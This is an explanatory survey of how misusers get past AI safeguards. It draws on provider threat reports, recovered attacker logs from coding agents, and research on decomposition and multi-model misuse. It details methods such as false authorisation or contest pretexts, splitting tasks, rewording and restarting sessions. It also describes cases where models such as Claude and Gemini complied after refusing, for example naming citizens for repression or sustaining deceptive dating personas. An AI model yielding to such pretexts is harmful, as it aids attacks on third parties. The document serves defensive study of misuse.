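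Sellers can easily cheat these buyers, since few of them will complain to the police. Lin and colleagues paid for ten products and never received three of them: WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. BLACKHATGPT was the most expensive service they found, at $199 a month. Other forum users also complained that they had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and called FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams. The failure rate is high, but it comes from only ten purchases made in 2023.

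Resellers of access can steal their customers' accounts as well as their money. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Products that are delivered often work poorly. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services they tested for code to exploit two publicly documented flaws. Of the resulting programs, 22 compiled, but none worked. In a survey with 83 valid responses, people recognised 78% of the phishing emails the services wrote, compared with 69% of older ones written by people. The underlying models have improved greatly since then, but when BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models for its 2026 study, none could produce a ready-to-use tool. Prices ran from nothing to $990 a month.

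Adverts also stay up after the product stops working. By March 2024, only four of the nine products that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked, while 24 of the 25 original adverts were still online. Counts of underground listings, such as the rising totals that security companies publish, therefore include an unknown number of services that have closed or never existed.

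## What do the providers' own threat reports say about method?

Providers see their users' requests, so they are better placed than forum researchers to know how misusers get past safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish reports on misuse they have found, mainly to warn other security teams. The reports name attackers, describe victims and list malicious web addresses, but often leave out how the attacker got the model to help. Providers have good reason not to disclose a method that still works.

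### Google

Google Threat Intelligence Group updates its AI Threat Tracker every few months, using activity it sees on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Many of the users it describes work for governments. Names beginning with APT refer to established hacking groups, usually state-backed, and names beginning with UNC refer to clusters of activity that Google has not yet tied to a known group.

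In January 2025, Google reported a handful of attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards with template jailbreaks. Users had pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts with small changes, and Google said the attempts failed.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a pretext that got past Gemini's safeguards. A hacker with links to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker asked again, this time posing as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security specialists practise hacking systems set up for the purpose. Gemini then gave information that would help to exploit the system. The hacker later used the same pretext to ask for help with phishing, attacks on particular software and web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder remote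 control of a web server.

Most accounts of misuse give only a method or only a result. This one includes a refusal, a change of method and then a useful answer to much the same request, so posing as a contestant probably made the difference. Google notes that the prompts would have been harmless from a real contestant. It says it has since strengthened Gemini and its classifiers against such requests, but gives no figures on how often the pretext still works.

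An Iranian state group called TEMP.Zagros, or Muddy Water, also met refusals while developing malware. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google doesn't say whether these pretexts worked. The group also pasted in a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

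Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 update describes two Chinese groups that had different results with Gemini. APT31 claimed to be a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a set of automated hacking tools, and told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert. It used this story to have Gemini analyse ways of attacking specific American targets and draw up testing plans. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused the group's attempts to create prohibited capabilities, and Google doesn't mention the group trying to get round the refusals.

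Two other cases in the same update involve requests that looked harmless. Malware that Google calls HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program, which then downloads and runs the harmful part of the attack. Google thinks nobody would recognise the request as malicious without knowing what it was for. This is decomposition, with the malware's developer assembling the parts. In the other case, criminals got Gemini, ChatGPT and three other chatbots to present a malicious command as the fix for a common computer problem. They then used the chatbots' sharing features to show victims the conversation.

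Google also says it saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state groups and propaganda operations it tracks. It probably means attacks on the model itself, such as attempts to steal it, because the statement comes in a discussion of model extraction, in which companies and researchers send a model huge numbers of questions to train a copy on its answers. I would not read it as evidence that state hackers don't use jailbreaks, since the November cases show state groups trying to get round refusals.

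In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, or as an expert on compiled software, while looking for flaws in routers and a file-transfer system. Google calls this persona-driven jailbreaking. An appendix to the report classifies the observed behaviour using ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The appendix's only entry under jailbreaks is the use of expert personas and false stories.

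A persona is weaker evidence of a jailbreak than a false claim about a contest, because legitimate users also tell models to act as experts, expecting better answers. Google doesn't say whether Gemini had refused UNC2814 before the group tried a persona, or whether the persona changed what Gemini would do.

Google also found plenty of automation, but none that searched for jailbreaks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that exploits for them worked. A query-only jailbreak tool might produce similar traffic. Other groups registered accounts automatically or pooled accounts from several providers. Google describes the aim as getting past both safety guardrails and usage limits, although the tools it lists mostly disguise who is asking and replace banned accounts. Google concluded that attackers had not yet achieved breakthrough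 capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models.

Google published another edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, in September 2026. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, it uses findings from the second quarter of the year. An article in Hebrew, ynet's *גוגל* ("Google"), reports that Iranian influence operators told models to act as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare, so personas are also in use outside hacking. The article describes two other ways of dealing with safeguards:

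- UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, broke into organisations' cloud accounts and installed open-weight models there. The victims paid for the computing, and the monitoring on commercial APIs didn't apply.
- UNC6780, a criminal group, made use of refusals. It put text about making biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malicious code, so that AI security scanners would refuse to process the file.

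The next edition came out in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* says it describes frameworks that coordinate AI agents to scan targets, find weaknesses and generate attacks. The summary mentions resold access to models but no jailbreaks. How attackers get a model to cooperate may matter more as they hand more work to agents, because one successful set of instructions can then serve a whole campaign.

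### OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 report includes a clear case of decomposition. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious content. The developer then asked for individually harmless pieces of code and put them together.

Misusers also move between providers. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse, and Anthropic says this tip led it to a Kenyan operation. The operation was using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, which it passed off as spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic doesn't mention Claude refusing any of these requests.

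### Anthropic's case studies

GTG-1002 is the best known of Anthropic's numbered groups (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). Anthropic disclosed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, describes how the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source security-testing tools. Claude could then run commands, judge the results and decide what to do next, from scouting a network to taking data out of it. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

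According to Anthropic's original account, the GTG-1002 attackers used a pretext, telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. They also used decomposition, dividing the attack into tasks that looked innocent without the wider context. The most autonomous attack Anthropic had documented at that point therefore got past its safeguards with methods that need no knowledge of machine learning.

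Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that, apart from one distillation case, nobody in the report used its Fable or Mythos-class models, which have extra safeguards against hacking. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Fable 5 was available for only the last part of the period and misusers who were getting what they wanted from Claude Opus had little reason to switch.

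The cyber section describes six groups in detail, but Anthropic doesn't explain how any of them got Claude to do things it should refuse. Some used stolen keys, which explains how they got access but not why the model complied.

Anthropic connects GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group, to Midnight Blizzard, which is known for Russian state espionage. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took mail from at least eight. AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. The human operator mainly stepped in to edit the agents' stored instructions, known as skills.

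Claude should refuse to disguise malware for spies. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude ever refused, or whether the group used a pretext, split up the work or hid its purpose in the stored instructions.

The sections on influence operations and surveillance are more informative. They cover 19 operations, and in four of them Anthropic describes what the user did after a refusal:

- GTG-30006, an Iranian developer, was building malware and phishing pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were malicious on their face. The developer did better by splitting projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spreading them over later, smaller sessions.
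- GTG-14021 is a cluster of accounts linked to Chinese police and state security. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say what the further prompting consisted of.
- GTG-84005 ran a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic links to a company in Istanbul. Claude refused some requests and recognised one document as political defamation. The user negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.
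- GTG-04001 was a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants in order to get the security forces to act against them, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude objected to political criteria in a system for scoring staff, the user gave them neutral labels and carried on.

Anyone who is refused might try these things, and many of the ordinary chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey presumably did. The misusers differed mainly in what they wanted and how long they kept trying.

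Some government users told Claude fairly truthfully who the work was for. Anthropic reports that GTG-14022, probably a contractor, told Claude to act as a senior public-opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. A state security bureau within the GTG-14021 cluster wrote a similar role into a manual for its staff. The manual's prompt is reusable, like a template jailbreak, but its purpose may only have been to get reports in the right style. In one of the GTG-14021 cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened, so a disguise may have been unnecessary.

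Weapons developers hid more about themselves and their work. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. GTG-17001, which was drafting documents for a Chinese anti-torpedo system, claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic doesn't say whether the claim affected Claude's answers.

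### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a much larger sample than in the case studies. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse from a larger set of banned accounts. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the hacking techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

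Of these accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk among people who used only the chat interface, the API or coding agents. Most of the work was preparation, with 560 accounts using Claude to develop malware and only 54 using it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

The most common category, which the researchers found in 84.4% of the accounts, was what ATT&CK calls "defense evasion". The term means hiding from the victim's security products, for example by disguising malicious code or switching off antivirus software. It does not mean getting past Claude's safeguards. The category would include someone who asked for disguised malware with no pretext, but could miss someone who used an elaborate jailbreak to write a phishing email. ATT&CK has no category for jailbreaks, which MITRE lists separately in ATLAS.

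Guru and colleagues don't report how the accounts got round refusals, or how often Claude refused them. Their risk scores, which combine the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact, are only indirect evidence. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the rise suggests that many misusers were still getting substantial help from Claude as its safeguards improved.

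### The named cases compared

The table leaves out every group for which the providers describe neither a method nor a refusal, except GTG-20006, so it makes the reports look more informative about method than they are.

| Actor | Model | Task | Stated method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed hacker linked to China | Gemini | Exploiting a compromised system | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | Gemini refused, then helped |
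| TEMP.Zagros (Iran) | Gemini | Custom malware | Claimed to be a student or writing a paper | Google disrupted the campaign; what the pretexts obtained is unstated |
| APT31 (China) | Gemini | Analysing weaknesses of American targets | Claimed to be a security researcher; expert persona | Gemini did the analysis; Google disabled the group's assets |
| UNC795 (China) | Gemini | Intrusion tools | None stated | Gemini refused the prohibited requests |
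| UNC2814 | Gemini | Finding flaws in routers | Expert persona | Unstated |
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Espionage | False claim of defensive testing; decomposition | Broke into targets in several countries |
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | Claude | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine | None stated | Took mail from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-30006 (Iran) | Claude | Malware and phishing | Decomposition | Claude refused most direct requests but helped with many of the parts |
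| GTG-87001 (Yemen) | Claude | Missile guidance software | Hid the purpose; decomposition | Claude helped with some requests; a rocket test apparently failed |
| GTG-14021 (China) | Claude | Choosing citizens to suppress | Prompted again after a refusal | Claude named ten people |
| GTG-84005 (Turkey) | Claude | Election manipulation | Milder wording after refusals | The user kept building the platform |
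| GTG-04001 (Russia) | Claude | Propaganda | Anonymous sources; neutral labels | Claude refused the worst request, but the operation continued |

Nearly all the methods stated in the reports are pretexts, decomposition or rewording. Pretexts are more common in Google's reports and decomposition is more common in Anthropic's, which may be because of the cases each provider chose to include. Template jailbreaks appear only in Google's January 2025 report, where they failed, though the Chinese bureau's manual might also count as one. None of these cases involves a tool that searches for a working prompt only by querying the model.

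None of the methods in these reports involves surrogate optimisation or an adversarial suffix either. This is some evidence that attackers rarely use such attacks, because providers keep users' requests and a long unreadable string attached to a request for malware would be easy to notice. Google and Anthropic have also described methods that embarrassed them, including pretexts as simple as a student project. But a provider might well withhold a computed attack that still worked on its model. Providers also leave some methods unexplained, as Anthropic does for GTG-20006, and these gaps matter most for groups like it that probably have the skill to compute an attack on an open-weight model.

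## What do logs recovered from attackers' own machines show?

Coding agents keep logs on the computer where they run. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini tools and Cursor all record what the user typed, and some logs also include the model's replies, its written reasoning and the commands it ran. Attackers who use these tools therefore create records of their own attacks, which researchers can read if the attackers leave them on an exposed server or someone else's machine.

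Providers don't choose which of these logs come to light or what researchers publish from them, so the logs can fill some of the gaps in the providers' own reports. They also preserve the refusals and what the user tried next. But the logs that turn up usually come from careless people, and someone who asks for a scam letter on a chatbot's website leaves no such file. Nearly all of this evidence is about hacking, fraud and spam.

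### The Talos study

Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published the broadest study of these logs in August 2026. It collected prompt logs and related files from machines that had run the four tools above. Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

Talos sorted what it found into three categories: using AI to write malicious code, using it to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and vulnerability research, which includes hunting for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reporting flaws). Some of the people in the third category had probably done nothing wrong. One had given the agent a file listing the systems a company allowed testers to touch and what it paid for each class of flaw, and Talos thinks this person was a legitimate researcher.

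The study describes ten users, or groups of users, in some detail:

| User | What the user told the model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service operator | Claimed to be testing defences on a home network | Built the tools, then objected |
| Bulk mailer | Claimed the recipients were former customers | Objected, then withdrew the objection |
| French-speaking credential thief | Unknown, as Talos recovered no conversation | Unknown |
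| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Unknown, as the conversations don't cover the mining software | Unknown |
| Russian-speaking fraudster | Stored a claim of authorisation in the agent's memory | Helped build a scam chatbot |
| Spanish-speaking hacker | Gave the agent the persona of a criminal hacker | Objected, so the user switched to an uncensored model |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit | Split attacks into small, neutrally worded tasks | Objected rarely, if at all |
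| Novice bug hunters | Claimed to be working on bug bounties | Often demanded proof, sometimes gave way |
| Portuguese-speaking tester | Claimed to own some of the targets | Refused some attacks, helped with others |
| Chinese-speaking hacker | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | Helped; Talos mentions no refusal |

Talos found that users mostly got the model to comply by simply claiming to have permission. It found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate techniques. Claims to own the equipment were among the most common and often worked without any check. Users also often succeeded by calling the work a contest or a bug bounty. Some tried to authorise everything in advance, and others split risky work over several sessions and files.

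These are pretexts and decomposition, the same methods that Google and Anthropic describe. The logs are also fairly direct evidence that these users didn't try adversarial suffixes. A suffix only works if it's included in the request, so the log would show any that a user had tried in a coding agent. The logs are weaker evidence about query-only tools, which can send prompts to a provider's API without going through a coding agent. Talos might still have found such a tool among an attacker's other files, but it doesn't report one.

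It is harder to say how often the pretexts worked. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't give the number of logs or people in it. It doesn't count the users of each method or the requests that models refused, so no published figure supports "most of the time". It picked the cases to show the breadth of what it found, so the table can't serve as a tally either. Talos also doesn't say which model was involved in each case, only that the problem wasn't specific to one model or platform. If most of the logs came from older or weaker models, pretexts would look more effective than they are against the best-defended ones.

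### A late objection and a withdrawn one

The denial-of-service operator wanted software to flood a target with traffic from many machines until it stopped working. The operator told the model that the software was for testing protections on a home network. After the operator answered some questions about the target, the model wrote the tools. The operator seems to have understood little about programming and relied on the model for all the development.

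Once the tools existed, the operator began to complain that bots weren't connecting properly, and mentioned Android televisions. By then the operator appears to have controlled nearly 2,000 of these televisions, presumably without their owners' knowledge. The model started to object. The operator repeatedly claimed that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that their odd network addresses were meant to make the traffic realistic. The model had already delivered the basic software, but it kept objecting, which slowed further work because the operator had to argue for each repair.

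The bulk mailer's pretext was unrelated to security. The mailer had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which were still in use. The method was to send each one a message saying that the recipient's account with Tubely, an old social website, was being updated, and to record which messages arrived. The mailer asked the model whether this was legal.

The model's first answer sensibly distinguished a company cleaning up its own mailing list from one writing to strangers. It pointed out that customers of BigBasket, an online grocer, had never signed up to Tubely, and it called the messages "phishing-adjacent". When the mailer argued about the law, the model conceded a general point but still objected that the messages were deceptive.

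The mailer then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users, and the model reversed its assessment. It concluded that the recipients were Tubely users and that the subject lines were accurate. It also suggested that the files named after other companies were just batches of exported data that had been given those labels. The mailer had never claimed this, and had elsewhere described the same files as separate audiences, including 20 million BigBasket shoppers.

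Talos also traced Tubely's history and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it collected people's address books and sent invitations to their contacts. The model could have doubted the claim without that research, because the mailer's own files contained evidence against it.

### When models asked for proof

In other sessions, models were much harder to persuade. Talos describes a group of apparent novices who had little idea where to look and asked the agent to attack a company's systems and find something worth a bounty. The model often demanded proof of authorisation. In one session it told the user that testing without permission breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and asked for a link to the bounty programme or a written agreement. In another it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to create, change or delete anything, even if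 there was a bounty.

Even here, the model sometimes continued when told again that the work was for a bug bounty. Talos also says that one user asked for a backdoor on the target, but doesn't make clear whether the model supplied one.

Over 64 sessions, the model refused some of the Portuguese-speaking tester's requests and carried out others. It refused to run someone else's exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and recognised a supposed human-resources form as a way of stealing passwords. But after brief claims that the tester owned a site or server, it carried out password attacks and tried to get round a firewall. In one attack it tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. The tester may have been a genuine consultant for at least some of this work, since the files include a report credited to a security company.

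Models seem more likely to object when a request no longer fits the story the user has told. For example, a person testing a home network doesn't need thousands of televisions, and a bug bounty hunter has little need to delete a company's data. This pattern is far from reliable, as the bulk mailer's case shows. The Chinese-speaking hacker claimed to be in a contest, but the agent was working on live commercial services, including surveillance-camera platforms, and it found recordings it could play without an account.

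In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini says it is tough to see how providers can support legitimate security testers without helping criminals. Talos had a similar problem, since it often couldn't tell whether someone in the third category was working for a real client or had made one up.

### Two attackers' sessions in bulk

A smaller set of recovered logs comes closer to providing the denominator that Talos lacks. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a report by the security research group OALABS, describes an attacker who broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack others. The attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex onto the server. Before cleaning up, the friend downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave the researchers more than 1,000 agent sessions. The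 files document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

Across these sessions, Claude blocked the attacker nine times for violating its usage policy, and Codex blocked him once. He presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, a simulated attack that a company commissions to test its defences. When blocked, he reworded the request less aggressively and emphasised the authorisation more. This got round the block in most cases, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

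Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which both models often recognised as unlikely in a real exercise. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data. After he described the question as security research, Claude also ranked the victims by how much money their data might bring in.

Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions is a very low rate, but it is a rate per session, and one session can contain many requests. The count may also leave out times when the model argued against a request without a formal block. The Claude installation had belonged to a web developer whose computer the attacker broke into, and the directory still held some of the developer's sessions, so the number of attacker sessions may be lower than the 1,000 OALABS reports.

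The researchers ran into several policy blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs, whereas an attacker hit nine over a whole campaign. This suggests that the safeguards were responding more to wording than to what the user was doing. The researchers argue against stricter refusals, partly because attackers could turn to less restrictive models. Their preference is understandable, given that they do this sort of work for a living.

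The attacker was careless enough to ask Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, on the same installation he used for the break-ins. A more capable attacker might use other methods.

The other set of recovered logs comes from Aur0ra, a ransomware gang that locks or steals companies' data and demands payment. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found a server the gang had left exposed. It held 28 chat sessions between the gang's hackers and Cursor's agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, reports that Reuters examined part of the data itself and identified six of the victims.

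The hackers told the agent that the attacks were part of a simulation, and Gambit says the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations. It refused a handful of times, and the hackers nearly always got past a refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that the work was a test. Axios reports that attackers in the Talos study also opened new sessions partway through a task. Starting over takes no skill, and it probably helps because the new conversation doesn't contain the earlier refusal or whatever prompted it.

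One of the Aur0ra logs includes the agent's reasoning that the work was legal because this was a test environment. The log therefore shows the claim as the model's stated reason for complying, whereas most evidence about pretexts shows only that a claim came before compliance. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its behaviour.

Neither attacker faced the strongest safeguards. OALABS identifies the models in its logs as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and describes them as at least one generation behind the frontier. The recovered logs contain no attempts to use the same stories against Claude Fable 5's classifiers.

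### Pretexts that show up outside the logs

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) also describes attackers claiming a trusted role, for instance by telling the model to act as a security analyst or by saying they are cybersecurity students. Microsoft has also seen them rephrase requests, spread instructions over several exchanges and imitate the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The report gives no counts or success rates. It mentions that Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, produced malware by jailbreaking a model, but doesn't describe the jailbreak.

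Sysdig, a cloud-security company, found signs of hacking-contest pretexts in attacks on live systems. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attack programs that identified themselves to web servers with labels that referred to a contest and gave the catalogue number of the flaw they were exploiting. Similar words appeared in passwords and in the names of API keys and login sessions. Sysdig saw this from ten internet addresses, mostly in attacks on software for running AI models. One attacker then used a stolen Amazon key to try to reach the AI models that Amazon hosts.

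Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, thinks the attackers asked a model for an exploit, claimed it was for a contest, and used the resulting code almost unchanged. Models tend to name things after words in the request, and a human programmer would have little reason to put a flaw's catalogue number in a program's label. Two sources that Sysdig tracks separately used identical labels against the same target, which Clark interprets as people independently choosing the same pretext.

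Sysdig couldn't see the prompts, so it doesn't know which model wrote the code or whether that model would have refused without the story. The attackers may also have used the labels as a disguise, because Clark reports that the labels misled AI traffic-analysis tools into treating the attacks as harmless. The two sources used identical labels across several targets, which a shared tool or a single person would explain at least as well as independent prompting, so there may be fewer attackers than addresses. The passwords are the best reason to think that a model picked up at least some of this wording from a prompt, since an attacker gains little by making a password look harmless.

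## How much misuse needs no jailbreak at all?

Many misusers don't need a pretext to avoid a refusal, such as claiming to own the system they are attacking, because they only ask for things the provider allows. A scammer who wants a letter translated into German makes the same request as an honest exporter, and the harm comes from how the scammer uses the letter.

Decomposition also avoids refusals, but it starts from a task that the provider does forbid.

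The share of misuse that needs no jailbreak is unknown because nobody has published the counts needed to calculate it, but it is probably large. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that over the past year it had consistently found state-backed attackers using Gemini for coding, gathering information about targets and researching publicly known software flaws. Much of this is everyday office work. An Iranian group had Gemini translate and explain foreign phrases, and a North Korean group that poses as recruiters looked up job roles and salaries at defence companies.

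Anthropic found a large example in April 2026. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still carried on.

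Misusers sometimes mix harmless-looking requests with ones that reveal their purpose. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches as "individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan as a way round European trade controls.

### Why a safeguard that reads one request at a time misses this

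*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship of a model as a function applied to a text. The function passes permitted text on unchanged and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. Because the same text always gets the same verdict, if an exporter and a swindler send the same letter to translate, the provider must serve both or refuse both.

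With decomposition, the texts differ from the forbidden one, but each of them belongs to the permitted set. Suppose again that a provider forbids the recipe for one particular plum cake. The user knows only that it is a dense cake with prunes and brandy that keeps for months. She asks five questions in five separate conversations:

1. How long should prunes soak in brandy before baking?
2. What proportions of flour, butter, sugar and eggs will hold up a lot of fruit?
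3. Which spices go well with prunes?
4. How long, and at what temperature, should a dense cake bake in a 20-centimetre tin?
5. How should someone wrap a cake containing brandy so that it keeps until Christmas?

All five questions would pass, because thousands of home bakers ask the same things. A classifier on the output would not stop her either, since each answer is ordinary cookery advice. The complete recipe exists only in her notebook, which the provider cannot see. To stop her, the provider would have to refuse to answer at least one of these questions for everybody, or notice that one person had asked all five.

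If the cake's flavour depends on an ingredient the user has never heard of, these five questions won't reveal it. Glukhov and colleagues, who call the method "mosaic prompts", point out that the user may be able to get the overall plan from the model too. Their example is ransomware built from individually harmless functions, which a user could request in separate conversations. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer-security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring, since no content filter can guarantee safety without making the model much less useful.

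### How much the pieces give away

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether harmless-looking questions could extract dangerous knowledge. A small attacker model broke a forbidden question into sub-questions, put them to a larger target model, kept the useful parts of the replies and answered the original question itself.

The forbidden questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. The researchers chose biology and chemistry questions that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they ran a version of PAIR, the query-only tool that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

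Glukhov and colleagues measured how much the exchange increased the attacker's confidence in the correct answer. If *p* is the probability the attacker assigns to that answer beforehand and *q* the probability afterwards, the leak is *q* × log(*q*/*p*). The usual jailbreak test, which checks whether the target produced a forbidden answer, doesn't work here because the target never needs to produce one.

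Multiplying by *q* makes the measure reflect how much the attacker ends up knowing. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the probability by nine, but someone who gives the right answer 0.9% of the time has learned almost nothing. With natural logarithms, the leak is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

| Attacker | Subject | Leak from decomposition | Leak from PAIR | Flags per decomposition attack | Flags per PAIR attack |
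|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. Its attacks, typically six exchanges long, also set off the classifier less often. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it needed a clear answer to the very question the filter was meant to block, whereas decomposition gained something from every exchange. The experiment measures knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice answer, so it provides little evidence about whether the attacker could make anything dangerous.

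The same work includes a proof of what a provider would have to give up to prevent such leaks. Suppose the provider limits the expected leak from any one answer to ε. If the answers are independent, the leak from *k* answers is at most *k* × ε; if they aren't, the bound has an extra term. One way to enforce the limit is to give the real answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The share of real answers is then ε divided by the largest leak a single answer could cause.

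If one answer could leak at most 1 unit, and the provider will tolerate 0.5 units over ten questions, then the limit per question, ε, is 0.05 units and the model can answer only 5% of the time. The same limit applies to an honest user whose questions fall under the rule. No provider could sell a service like that for ordinary questions. But the calculation assumes the worst possible attacker and a provider that keeps no record of earlier conversations, so a provider that does keep track may be able to answer more often.

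### Using a strong model and a weak one together

Some parts of a harmful task can't be made to look harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a misuser can give those parts to a less restricted model. They argue that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. The misuser gives the difficult work to a strong hosted model and the malicious work to a weaker open-weight model.

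The goal of the main experiment was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might try to slip into a shared software project. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The strong model, from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw. The weak model then edited the program to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

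Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded because it refused. Llama alone succeeded 2% of the time, or 3% when it split the task and did both steps itself, so splitting the task made little difference without the stronger model. Opus and Llama had the largest gain of any pair. Adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24% to 50%, and Mixtral's only from 25% to 31%.

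In another test, the weak model did the splitting. For each of 130 hacking tasks, it invented three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22% with help from Opus. The gain was smaller, but the attacker didn't have to work out the pieces.

A language model wrote the problems in both experiments and another marked the results, which Jones and colleagues accept as a limitation. They also didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they say a better jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks. The models are now several generations old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age, because a hosted model that nobody could jailbreak would still do the harmless part of the work.

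Here the open-weight model does the part that the hosted model would refuse, rather than serving as a practice target.

### HONESTCUE and Hephaestus

The simplest real-world example is HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in September 2025. The malware runs the code Gemini writes directly in memory, without saving it as a file, and that code downloads the next piece of malware. The request looks harmless on its own because much legitimate software, such as installers, also downloads and runs files.

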